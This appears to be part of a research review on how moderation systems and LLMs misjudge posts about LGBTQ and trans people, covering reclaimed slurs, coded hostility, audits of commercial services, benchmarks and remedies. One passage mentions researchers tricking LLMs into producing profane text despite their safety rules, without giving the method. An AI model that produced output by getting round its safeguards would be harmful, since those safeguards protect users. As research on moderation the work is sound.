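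Other speech about LGBTQ people is religious. One commenter in the study by Goyal and colleagues asked how a gay priest can sacrifice having a wife if he never wanted one. Four of the five LGBTQ raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Depending on which group a moderation rule followed, it would either restrict an argument about church teaching or leave up a comment that most of the LGBTQ raters found toxic.

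A policy can protect a belief without protecting every way of expressing it. It could allow "Girls' races should be for people born female" and still ban "Keep that creature off the track" (both examples are invented). The hardest cases are sentences like the caption about the runner, which applies the belief to a named child. The Board's minority considered the caption harassment, but banning all such sentences would stop people with gender-critical views from saying what they believe about the case under debate.

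Over-removal affects both sides of this dispute. In June 2024, Instagram disabled the accounts of Sex Matters and several other gender-critical groups and individuals, and it restored Sex Matters' account only after an appeal. The free-speech group FIRE welcomed Meta's changes and noted the company's estimate that 10% to 20% of its removals were mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, mentioned reports that such mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ content, and hoped Meta would apply its lighter rules to everyone.

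Platforms could also label posts in detail but remove few of them. EFF generally prefers tools other than removal for problematic speech. The Board's majority suggested that Meta could stop recommending intolerant posts or limit how people share them. Lu and Jurgens's opposition to automatic bans also fits this approach. Lameiro and colleagues want platforms to moderate transphobia better, but they also designed their classifier so users can filter their own feeds without depending on a platform's policy. They describe an existing browser extension, Shinigami Eyes, that marks accounts red if it classifies them as anti-trans and green if it classifies them as trans-friendly.

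Filtering lets a trans user avoid a post without silencing its author. It does little about a post that incites other people, who will still see it. Labels can also be unfair. The list behind Shinigami Eyes is not public, so outsiders can't check why an account is marked red, and many gender-critical people would object to the label itself.

### Reading an "anti-trans" label

A platform's rules may allow a post that a study labels "anti-trans". Suppose a test contains 100 posts with that label, of which 40 break the platform's policy. A model that applies the policy flags 38 of those 40 and 2 of the others. Its recall is 0.40 by the study's labels and 0.95 by the policy. Anyone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model fails to recognise hostility, even though it is mostly applying the platform's policy correctly.

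This defence works only for a model that was applying a policy. Leitner and colleagues asked LLaMA 3 whether videos were anti-trans, not whether they broke TikTok's rules, so the videos it missed count as errors by the study's definition. Annotators may also be right to call a post hostile even if a platform allows it, since the Board's majority acknowledged that the two posts could be "deeply offensive and even hurtful".

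Labels based on a policy can also go out of date. Meta applies its current rules to all content on its platforms, including old posts. A post claiming that trans people don't exist would have broken one of Meta's most serious rules on 6 January 2025, but Meta removed that rule the next day. Scoring a model against labels from 2024 would wrongly penalise it for allowing such a post under the new policy, unless the post broke another rule.

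Knowing that the author is trans doesn't settle whether a post is hostile either. In an invented example, a trans woman writes, "Nonbinary people are bored attention-seekers, and they make the rest of us look ridiculous." A moderation model that treats "trans woman" in a biography as proof of friendly intent would allow this post. Lameiro and colleagues warn that transphobia from queer people can be harder to recognise than conservative transphobia. The TikTok study has too few examples of hostility within the community to estimate how often a model would miss it.

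## Do moderation systems now in use make these errors?

Moderation systems now in use probably make these errors, but nobody outside the platforms can say how often. Researchers who audited commercial moderation services in 2024 found that the services missed a lot of implied hostility and gave sentences higher hate scores when they mentioned gay people. Few audits report results for trans people separately. None of the audits described below tested a live platform, where software, written rules, user reports and human reviewers all affect what happens to a post.

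### What is replacing Perspective?

Much of the research on moderation errors used Perspective, which closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and won't help users move to another service. It says that AI has advanced and fewer people need a standalone tool. The closure affects a lot of moderation. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media.

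General-purpose LLMs are an obvious replacement. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, one user asked whether to switch to an LLM and another said yes. Someone else in the thread complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community and was told to try a newer version. A small forum's treatment of reclaimed slurs may therefore depend on which model its administrator chooses.

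It is harder to find out what the largest platforms use. Chance and Chang write that platforms are turning to LLMs but don't name any. In its 2026 index, GLAAD cites an August 2025 Gizmodo article about TikTok shifting to AI moderation with mass layoffs, but "AI moderation" could mean an LLM, an older classifier or both. GLAAD also complains that social media companies disclose too little about how they use AI. As a result, researchers mostly test services that anyone can buy or download.

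### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. Two of their four test collections are especially useful here. Hostility is mostly open in Civil Comments, which contains long comments written by people, and usually implied in ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements. Half of the texts in each test were hateful. The rates below are for hate speech in general, not only posts about LGBTQ people.

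| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% (calculated) |
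| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The published figure for OpenAI in the last column is 33.2%, which conflicts with the model's other results. Its overall accuracy of 70.3% should be the average of its accuracy on harmless texts (94.4%) and on hateful ones, because the test had equal numbers of both. It must therefore have missed 53.8% of the hateful texts. Its published F1 score also fits 54%, not 33%. OpenAI's model was probably no better than Amazon's at catching implied hostility.

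Four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful ToxiGen statements. Google's missed fewer, but only because it flagged so much content of all kinds. Perspective missed the most, but its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Its failure here is less serious than the one Lu and Jurgens found on tweets about trans issues, where its ranking was close to random.

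For individual groups, the researchers used a "pinned" AUC. They built a test set in which half the texts were about the group and the other half were a random sample of the whole collection. As with an ordinary AUC, 0.5 is chance. These are the scores for LGBTQ people:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Google Natural Language | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
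| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all five services let through too much implied hostility, especially against LGBTQ people. The evidence for the claim about LGBTQ people is mixed. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service did no better than chance for LGBTQ people, and Amazon's and Perspective's AUCs for them were the second lowest of eight groups. But OpenAI's AUC for them was in line with its AUCs for other groups. On HateXplain, a collection of short social media posts, three of the five services had a higher AUC for LGBTQ people than for any other group. A low AUC also can't show whether a service missed hostility or gave high hostility scores to harmless posts.

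The evidence that the services react to words about LGBTQ people is stronger. The researchers took sentences that mentioned a minority and replaced only the identity word with its majority counterpart. In harmless sentences, words for LGBTQ people raised the hate score more than words for any other group, in every service. The word "gay" and its variants raised the score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. If a harmless sentence about straight people scored 0.35, the same sentence about gay people would score about 0.59. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag it, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would not.

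Neither the AUC scores nor the published averages from the word swaps are for trans people alone. The researchers mention "trans" among the words in wrongly flagged sentences where people were reclaiming a slur or answering abuse, but don't give a rate.

They also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's, and none of Google's or Perspective's. These are shares of each service's false alarms, so they depend on how often reclaimed slurs appear in the test data. Perspective wrongly flagged many reclaimed slurs in QueerReclaimLex, so its zero here doesn't mean it handles them well. The researchers considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, so those weren't errors.

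OpenAI has since replaced the model tested in this audit, and Perspective is about to close. The other three companies may also have changed their services. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI for not documenting which models they use and when they update them, so a customer might not notice a change.

### The same sentence in seven systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared newer systems. They tested OpenAI's replacement model, a moderation model from the French company Mistral, four general-purpose LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. They used software to build the test sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", sometimes with a call for exclusion or violence at the end. Each of the 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences.

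Average scores for identical sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation model. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the choice of system determines what gets classified as hate speech, but the averages alone don't prove that, because a platform can choose its own threshold. In a hypothetical example, one system gives hostile posts 0.55 and harmless ones 0.05, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.40. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, both would make the same decisions. The difference in scores matters most when customers keep the default settings, as many small sites probably do.

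Sentences about sexual orientation had the highest average score of any category (0.82) and the least variation. The averages were 0.77 for gender and 0.56 for level of education. The gender category covers nine groups, so its average doesn't measure how sentences about trans people in particular scored. All of these sentences are openly hostile, so a system could give them high scores and still miss posts like the one about pest control.

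In their audit, Chance and Chang also found large differences in how well systems handled reclaimed slurs. Whether a system was built for moderation was a poor predictor of how well it did. They conclude that what happens to a post containing a reclaimed slur depends more on which vendor a platform uses than on any stated policy.

OpenAI's current moderation model made both kinds of error in that audit. It often gave high hate and harassment scores to posts that community members considered reclaimed, and it gave hate scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the "b-word". The paper also attributes labels and written explanations to the model, but these are weaker evidence than the scores. Chance and Chang describe the model as returning only scores, so it isn't clear how it could have written explanations.

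### Impossible numbers for gay people

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the source of the earlier figure of 508 wrongly flagged texts about gay people, reports numbers that can't be right. The audit repeats *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which six LLMs wrote friendly and hostile texts about 34 identity groups and the researchers labelled the texts by hand.

| Texts about gay people | Total | Hateful | Harmless |
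|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 222 | 84 | 138 |
| New collection | 314 | 139 | 175 |
| Flagged by Perspective, as published | 595 | 87 | 508 |

Perspective can't have flagged 508 harmless texts when each collection contains fewer than 200. The researchers blame their choice of thresholds because the problem disappeared when they reran the test with the original study's results, but a threshold can't produce more errors than there are texts. A counting mistake, such as including texts about other groups, seems more likely. So the result isn't evidence that Perspective treats posts about gay people especially badly, and the same doubt applies to the other detectors that appeared to fail on this group.

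*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports precision and recall for OpenAI's current moderation model and Perspective on the original 7,838 texts. These figures imply that OpenAI's model flagged about 16% of the harmless texts and missed 15% of the hateful ones. For Perspective, the rates were about 23% and 13%. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave each system its best F1 on these same texts, so both systems would probably do somewhat worse on a real site.

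Some of the harmless texts are compliments full of swearing, which the researchers tricked LLMs into writing despite their safety rules. They look a little like friendly banter, but no gender-queer person wrote them for friends. F1 fell from 0.84 on the machine-written texts to 0.52 on comments written by people for OpenAI's model, and from 0.82 to 0.48 for Perspective. A different mix of hateful and harmless comments may explain part of that drop.

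The original collection has separate categories for trans women, trans men, trans people in general and nonbinary people, which together contain 899 texts. The researchers report each detector's results by group as F1 scores.

There is one figure specifically for nonbinary people, from a test of the LLM GPT-5 Mini. Before using the model to label their new texts, the researchers checked it against the human labels in the original collection. Its F1 score was 0.865 overall but 0.771 for texts about nonbinary people, the third lowest of the 34 groups. It scored higher for all three trans categories.

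Nearly half of this gap arises because only 36% of the texts about nonbinary people were hateful, compared with 46% overall, and a smaller share of hateful texts lowers F1. At its usual error rates, GPT-5 Mini would have had an F1 of about 0.82 on these texts. The rest of the gap is roughly a dozen extra errors in 218 texts. This could be a real weakness, but a model tested on 34 groups will do badly on a few by chance.

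Across all groups, GPT-5 Mini's most common mistake was labeling harmless texts as hateful, which it did 748 times. It missed hateful texts 270 times.

### Did the developers train on the test?

The services' best scores may come from familiarity with the test data. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which its developer published, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used. OpenAI's earlier moderation model had an F1 of 0.999 on HateCheck, and *HateBench* suggests that OpenAI may have trained it on some of those test cases.

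If a commercial model was trained on HateCheck's posts, its near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would treat a new post. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the LLMs that did well on it in 2026 may also have been trained on it. A test with unpublished posts would avoid this problem.

### What LGBTQ users and advocates report

Each year, GLAAD scores six large platforms from 0 to 100 on their treatment of LGBTQ users. In 2026, TikTok scored 56, Instagram 41, Facebook 40, Threads 39, YouTube 30 and X 29. All except TikTok scored lower than in 2025.

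GLAAD's scores are based on 14 indicators of each platform's policies and product features, not on how accurately it classifies posts. YouTube's score fell by 11 points partly because it had cut back on publishing workforce diversity figures, which has no direct effect on whether its software recognises a reclaimed slur. GLAAD is also an advocacy group, so its indicators reflect the policies it campaigns for. A gender-critical group would choose different indicators and might rank the platforms differently.

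GLAAD also concludes that platforms suppress LGBTQ content disproportionately, by removing it, withholding advertising income, restricting it to adults or quietly showing it to fewer people. It wants platforms to use AI to flag posts for human review rather than remove them automatically.

In 2025, GLAAD and two other campaign groups surveyed more than 7,000 Meta users in 86 countries, mostly women and LGBTQ people. Of these, 72% said they had seen harmful content in their feeds, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. The survey is good evidence that many of these users felt worse off, but it can't measure how much hostility Meta's systems missed, because respondents decided for themselves what was harmful, and people worried about a rule change are more likely to answer a survey about it.

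### Who or what removed the post?

Suppose the friendly dinner invitation disappears from a trans woman's account. There are at least four possible causes:

- A model misread the slur as an attack.
- The platform's rules ban the word for everyone, and the model applied them correctly.
- A hostile user reported the post, and the platform hid it while it waited for review.
- A human reviewer made the mistake.

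The author may get the same short notice in every case, so she can't tell a survey which one happened. The causes can also combine, since a model might have given the invitation a middling score that would have had no effect without the user's report. Better software would help in the first case but not in the second, where the platform would have to change its rules.

Moderation is even harder to trace when the platform restricts a post without removing it. Hartmann and colleagues list several of these milder measures, including age limits, blocking a post in some countries and not recommending it to anyone. A user whose post gets little attention may suspect such a measure when the post was only unpopular, or may never learn that one was applied.

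Comparing groups of users doesn't solve the problem. Suppose trans users each post 200 times a month and lose four posts, while other users each post 50 times and lose one. Both groups lose 2% of their posts, but a survey that asks people how many removals they have had would find four times as many per person among trans users. Even if the survey adjusted for how often people post, it would have to establish how many of the removed posts broke a rule, and usually only the platform still has those posts.

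Surveys are still useful for finding problems. If many drag performers report losing posts that contain the same word, researchers know to test that word.

### What outsiders can't count

To measure wrongful removals, a researcher needs a random sample of posts that includes removed ones, but a collection of public posts contains only those that moderation left up. For each removed post, the researcher would also need to know what triggered the review, the model's score, the threshold, the version of the rules and whether a person made the final decision.

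Hartmann and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request such data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, but not from separate moderation services. Google, for example, has to provide data as a large platform, but its subsidiary Jigsaw doesn't have to.

Even researchers with full access would work slowly, because reclaimed slurs are rare. If one post in 10,000 contained a reclaimed queer slur (an invented rate), a researcher would need a random sample of four million posts to find about 400 that did. With 400, the margin of error on the share wrongly removed would be up to five percentage points either way. Searching for particular slurs would be much quicker but would miss new slang and unusual spellings.

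A platform can't calculate a separate error rate for trans users unless it knows who they are. GLAAD warns that involuntary outing can lead to violence or prosecution in some countries, so a list of trans users would be dangerous to keep. It would be safer to sample posts about trans people, including removed ones, and have trans annotators and others label them without seeing the posters' names. This would measure errors on these posts but miss errors on trans users' posts about anything else.

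## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

Most remedies that researchers have tested reduce one kind of error and risk increasing the other. The table groups them by what they change.

| What changes | Remedy | Error that should fall | Error that may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Trans and nonbinary people label the posts a model learns from | Both, on posts like those in the training set | Both, on other platforms; also flags on disputed opinions |
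| Author information | The model sees a biography or a stated identity | Wrongful flags on reclaimed slurs | Missed abuse by people who claim membership |
| Instructions | The model follows a written policy or plays a persona | Wrongful flags if the wording is lenient, missed hostility if it is strict | The opposite one |
| Who decides | People review slurs and disputed posts | Wrongful removals | Hostility that waits in a queue or never enters it |
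| Threshold | Each community sets its own | Whichever error the community fears more | The other one |
| Consequence | One user gets a warning or a filter | Wrongful removals | Hostility that everyone else still sees |

### Labels from trans and nonbinary annotators

For TIDEs, Lameiro and colleagues collected 3,479 posts from four platforms: 990 from Truth Social, 889 from Reddit, 873 from Tumblr and 727 from YouTube. The lead researcher and one of four paid annotators, all trans or nonbinary, labelled each post as transphobic or not. They disagreed about 543 posts (16%) and settled every one by discussion. The final set has 1,572 transphobic posts and 1,907 others.

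Almost half of the disagreements (250) came from Tumblr, where the team had searched gender-critical tags. The annotators disagreed about 29% of Tumblr posts but only 9% of YouTube comments. In one case, a commenter couldn't see why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator read this as misgendering a trans woman, and the other as defending a trans man. They settled on "transphobic" because the commenter was judging a person's gender by appearance.

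The team trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of the posts and tested it on 10%. It had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.81. The published table gives Perspective's toxicity score a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.59 at a threshold of 0.1, but these two numbers have almost certainly changed places. If *h* is the share of transphobic posts in the test, *p* the precision and *r* the recall, then

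1 − accuracy = *h*[(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

Perspective's accuracy of 0.63 fits its published precision and recall only if *h* is 0.79. But DeBERTa's results imply an *h* of 0.51, and so do Perspective's if its precision and recall are swapped. The swapped values also fit Perspective's threshold of 0.1, which is low enough that recall should be high and precision poor. The scores for identity attacks have the same problem, so the table below swaps precision and recall back in both sets of scores.

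| Model | Transphobic posts caught | Other posts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 91% | 66% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 80% | 39% |
| Word-count model | 70% | 11% |
| DeBERTa | 74% | 10% |

On this reading, Perspective caught more transphobic posts than DeBERTa did, but only by flagging two thirds of the posts that weren't transphobic. The advantage of training on community labels was a much lower rate of false alarms. DeBERTa's recall was just four percentage points higher than that of a model that only counts words, a difference of about seven posts.

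DeBERTa did worse on Reddit and YouTube, especially in recall, and these platforms had the fewest transphobic posts to learn from (14% and 19%, against 86% on Truth Social). It did worse still on platforms it wasn't trained on. When the team trained it on the other three platforms and tested it on Reddit, its accuracy was 0.27 and its F1 was 0.43, the scores a model gets by flagging practically every post. In the same test on Truth Social, it missed about 60% of the transphobic posts, judging from the published scores.

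One likely reason is that the team found the posts by searching Truth Social for the word "transgender", and most of the results were hostile. In the word-count model, "transgender" became the strongest sign of transphobia by a wide margin. DeBERTa may have learned something similar, because it flagged the harmless question "You are transgender, right?" and a post criticising the Nazis for targeting "transgender folks". Annotators who know the community well can't prevent this if a word is already linked to hostility in the collected posts.

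The labels also reflect what the annotators considered transphobic. Under their codebook, transphobia includes worries about medical treatment for trans children and approval of laws that restrict trans people. A platform that removed everything the model flagged would remove some political opinions that its own rules may allow. The codebook also lists "cross-dresser" as improper language, with no entry for friendly use, although annotators were told to use their own judgement. A model trained on such labels could flag the tired drag fan who wanted "none of you cross dressers" to talk to them.

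Lameiro and colleagues did not compare their model with an LLM. They wanted a model that trans people could keep using even if a technology company turned against trans people. They consider their model suitable for flagging posts but not yet for removing or hiding them.

### Does a biography help?

The MultiPRIDE competition tested whether systems recognise reclaimed slurs better when they can read the author's biography. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes its 4,983 posts, with 1,811 in Italian, 1,711 in English and 1,461 in Spanish. Five native speakers judged each post, and the majority decided whether its LGBTQ-related term was reclaimed. Nineteen teams entered. Their systems received only the post in one task and both the post and the biography in the other, which covered Italian and Spanish.

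The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts. A system that never labelled a post "reclaimed" would have scored between 0.45 and 0.48. The counts below come from the published precision and recall.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best macro F1, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reclaimed posts that system found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
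| Other posts it called reclaimed | 15 of 586 | 28 of 497 | 45 of 626 |
| Best macro F1 with biographies | 0.90 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The best English system missed almost two thirds of the reclaimed posts, and two thirds of the posts it labeled reclaimed were not. But the English annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance, so nobody could expect a system to match their labels closely.

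The Italian score looks much better partly because individual words often indicated the right answer. "Forcio", a scrambled spelling of the anti-gay slur "frocio", appeared only in reclaimed posts. "Trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and 5 that were. "Frocio" itself was harder to classify, with 43 reclaimed uses and 105 others. The organisers also selected posts containing words such as "pride" or "rainbow", which make reclamation easier to spot than in the dinner invitation.

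Not all the "other" posts are hostile. A Spanish tweet celebrating Pride counts as "other" because it contains no reclaimed language. So the scores can't show how much abuse a platform would let through if it exempted every post a system labeled as reclaimed.

Biographies did not help overall. Of 22 submitted systems with a score in both tasks, 14 did worse with biographies and 8 did better. The largest gain in macro F1 was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. The organisers matched runs by number, so some pairs may differ in other ways. Two of the teams whose scores fell most blamed noise, because many biographies contain text like "Music lover" or "Madrid". A biography is a much weaker clue than the direct statement of identity that reduced some wrongful flags in the tests by Dorn and colleagues.

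*MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) describes a system that counted words and short strings of letters, gave rarer ones more weight, and learned which of them went with reclaimed use. It found 113 of the 139 reclaimed Italian tweets in the final test when given only the tweet, but 102 when the user's biography was added. Its precision rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.89, so biographies made this system more cautious about calling anything reclaimed. A platform that added biographies to this system would wrongly remove more friendly posts and miss slightly less abuse.

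### Word counts against LLMs

The word-count system ranked second of 24 entries in Italian, including the organisers' own baseline. Crescenzi and colleagues also tested two small LLMs on 218 tweets, without giving them any training examples. Qwen 1.5B labelled 216 of the tweets as reclaimed. Qwen 7B, which also received biographies, correctly labelled 29 of the 42 reclaimed tweets but also labelled 107 of the 176 others as reclaimed. The comparison favours the word-count system because it was trained on 868 labelled tweets.

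Even after training, a very small LLM did worse than an older kind of language model built for tasks such as classification. *I2C At MultiPRIDE* (Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez, 2026) trained generative LLMs on the competition's data and compared them with one of these older models, XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in all three languages, with 0.84 against 0.62 in Italian, 0.71 against 0.49 in Spanish and 0.57 against 0.49 in English. However, the LLM used for Italian and English has only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

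The one commercial LLM in the competition, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, won in English using a database of reclaimed terms. It came near the bottom in Italian and ninth in Spanish. In Spanish it found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts, more than any other system that was given only the post, but it also wrongly labeled 116 other posts as reclaimed. The Spanish winner found 52 and wrongly labeled 28. A platform that mainly wants to stop removing friendly posts might reasonably prefer Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower rank.

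Retrieving similar examples for a model does not always reduce its errors. When Crescenzi and colleagues let their word-count model look up similar tweets in an Italian collection about homophobic and transphobic hate, the number of reclaimed tweets it found fell from 113 to 97. They attribute the drop to the collection, in which slurs are often hostile. In the TikTok study, retrieved examples helped LLaMA 3 recognise support but not hostility.

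### Guessing who is queer

Software can guess an author's identity when their biography doesn't state it. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 to guess from the tweet, biography and writing style whether each author was LGBT. It labelled the author as LGBT for 430 of 1,086 Italian tweets and 362 of 876 Spanish ones. They trained a second model to reproduce these guesses and combined it with a model for detecting reclaimed slurs.

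The combination was no better than an ordinary model that received the same tweets and biographies. In development tests, its macro F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the ordinary model, and neither difference was statistically significant. It also misclassified some vicious posts as reclaimed, including one in which the user hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay men and lesbians. Tedeschini and Fasulo suspect that the guess about the author may sometimes have outweighed the content of the tweet.

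They acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping. They describe the guesses as hints for training and don't claim to have identified anyone. But their prompt asked the LLM directly whether the user belonged to the LGBT community, and a platform could store the answers.

Suppose a platform has a million users, 5% of them queer, and its software correctly guesses whether someone is queer for 80% of queer users and 80% of everyone else. It would label 230,000 people queer, but only 40,000 of them would be. A leak would out those 40,000 and lead people to suspect that the other 190,000 are queer too. That risk is far too great for a method that hasn't yet improved moderation.

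A platform could instead rely only on what authors choose to say about themselves. This avoids guessing, but it doesn't help trans people who keep their identity private, and anyone can falsely write "trans woman, Leeds" in their profile.

Claims of membership would still be useful if a few were false. At the harm rates in QueerReclaimLex, a post with a slur is more likely to be harmless than harmful as long as fewer than about half of such posts come from authors who falsely claim membership. For a platform that considers a missed attack three times as bad as a wrongful removal, the limit is about one in seven. The real limit may be lower still, because people who lie about membership are probably more abusive than the average outsider. It could be reasonable to count a claim of membership in a post's favour, but the claim shouldn't exempt the post from review.

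### Rules in the prompt

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, provided the model accepts them. In Chance and Chang's audit, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard gave verdicts under built-in categories, so the researchers couldn't use the prompt to correct how the models treated reclaimed slurs. Majumdar and colleagues were able to replace the built-in policy of Llama Guard 4, a later model in the same family as LlamaGuard 3, with Bluesky's. But using a custom policy can require more computation. With another model, Shieldstral, they had to ask ten questions about every post, one for each kind of harm, and include the full policy each time.

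OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to follow whatever policy a developer supplies. TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so a drag forum could run it with its own rule about slurs. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one. Both scored higher than the much larger GPT-5 model that OpenAI also tested.

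These numbers understate the model's accuracy on any single policy, because OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. Assuming five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 46% of the time. The numbers don't show whether the errors were wrongful flags or missed violations, and there appears to be no published test of gpt-oss-safeguard on reclaimed slurs or coded hostility towards trans people.

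Tests of a related model suggest that coded hostility would be difficult to detect. *SoftHateBench* (2026) includes gpt-oss-20b, the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the smaller safeguard model. It recognised 78.7% of hateful posts from existing collections, but only 48.9% of posts that expressed hostility through reasoned argument. The figure fell to 28.6% and 10.7% on two harder versions. These posts were written to comply with typical moderation policies, so a model that follows such a policy should allow many of them. A platform that wants to catch them would have to rewrite its rules, which would risk removing sincere arguments about sport or single-sex spaces.

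Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how much a written policy changes a model's decisions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to remove or allow 500 tweets, of which 150 were hate speech, 200 were offensive but not hateful, and 150 were neither. The models decided first without a policy, then with either a lenient policy to remove only explicit dehumanisation or a strict one to remove slurs and offensive language regardless of intent.

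The lenient policy reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's. The strict policy reversed 48% of Llama's decisions to allow a tweet and 58% of Mistral's. Barreto and colleagues treat every unchanged decision as resistance to the policy, but many of those decisions were correct. For Llama, we can separate the correct decisions from resistance using their figures for each kind of tweet.

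- Without a policy, Llama allowed 127 tweets, and 99 of them were neither hateful nor offensive. The strict policy gave it no reason to remove those 99.
- With the strict policy, it changed its mind about 61 of the 127. Only 28 were hateful or offensive, so it must have started removing at least 33 harmless tweets.
- With the lenient policy, it still removed 183 tweets. At most 146 of these were hate speech, so at least 37 removals went against the policy.

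Strict wording therefore caused many wrongful removals, and lenient wording still allowed some. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. After training on 1,500 examples of the strict policy, Llama removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive tweets and only 5 of the 99 harmless ones. This was a clear success by the dataset's labels, but Barreto and colleagues report it as a failure because the share of reversed decisions fell from 48% to 21%.

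These are small models, and the tweets are not specifically about trans people. The strict policy is still a useful warning, because a rule against slurs "regardless of intent" would remove the dinner invitation even if the model followed it perfectly.

### Playing a persona

Unlike an identity prompt, a persona prompt gives the model someone to imitate when it judges the post, for example "You are a trans woman who moderates a support forum." This appeals to platforms because they could ask for the community's view without hiring anyone from the community. In the closest test so far, by Gajewska and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more implicit hate after consulting a copy of itself that answered from the target group's perspective.

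Personas can also change a model's verdicts for no good reason. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small LLMs the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire and asked whether posts were hate speech. On a collection of about 20,000 tweets, all hateful or offensive, two personas of Qwen 7B that differed in only one of the questionnaire's four traits disagreed on about 63% of the tweets. One persona leaned towards "yes" on every tweet, so the other answered "no" to about 63% of them.

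People of different types also disagreed, but much less. Among 293 volunteers who judged 20 posts, the strictest type called 67.5% of the posts hate speech, and the most lenient types called slightly under half hate speech. Yuan and colleagues conclude that LLMs exaggerate such differences.

None of the 16 personas was queer. A "trans woman" persona might recognise friendly uses of slurs more often, or it might flag every mention of trans people because the model associates trans women with being abused. Even a good persona gives one answer to questions on which trans people disagree. A platform that wanted to use one would first have to compare its labels with those of several real trans women, and once it had the women's labels, it might do better to use them directly.

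### Human reviewers and local thresholds

Chance and Chang conclude that prompts can't supply the context needed to judge a reclaimed slur. They recommend that platforms automate only decisions that don't depend on the speaker's identity and send the rest to human moderators. They also want communities to help write the policy and platforms to audit a system for each community before using it.

Human review should reduce wrongful removals if the reviewers know the language, but it can still fail. Two human reviewers passed the Polish post about curtains. Even the annotators for TIDEs, who had personal experience of transphobia, disagreed on one post in six before discussing them. If a platform used a single reviewer, the decision on many such posts would depend on who reviewed them. Two reviewers with time for discussion cost more than twice as much as one.

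How a platform chooses posts for review also determines which errors reviewers can fix. If it sends only posts that contain slurs, reviewers will see the dinner invitation but not the pest-control post. The platform must also decide whether to hide a post while it waits for review. Hiding it punishes a friendly author for hours or days, but leaving it up gives an attack time to spread.

Reviewing this material can also be hard on the reviewers. Lameiro and colleagues encouraged their annotators to take frequent breaks and let them stop at any time without penalty. A commercial moderation team with a daily quota would find it hard to do the same, and a platform that gave trans reviewers all the posts about trans people would have them reading abuse of people like them all day.

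Communities can also set their own thresholds, so that a drag forum is more lenient than a support group. But a lenient threshold also protects posts by outsiders who come to harass members.

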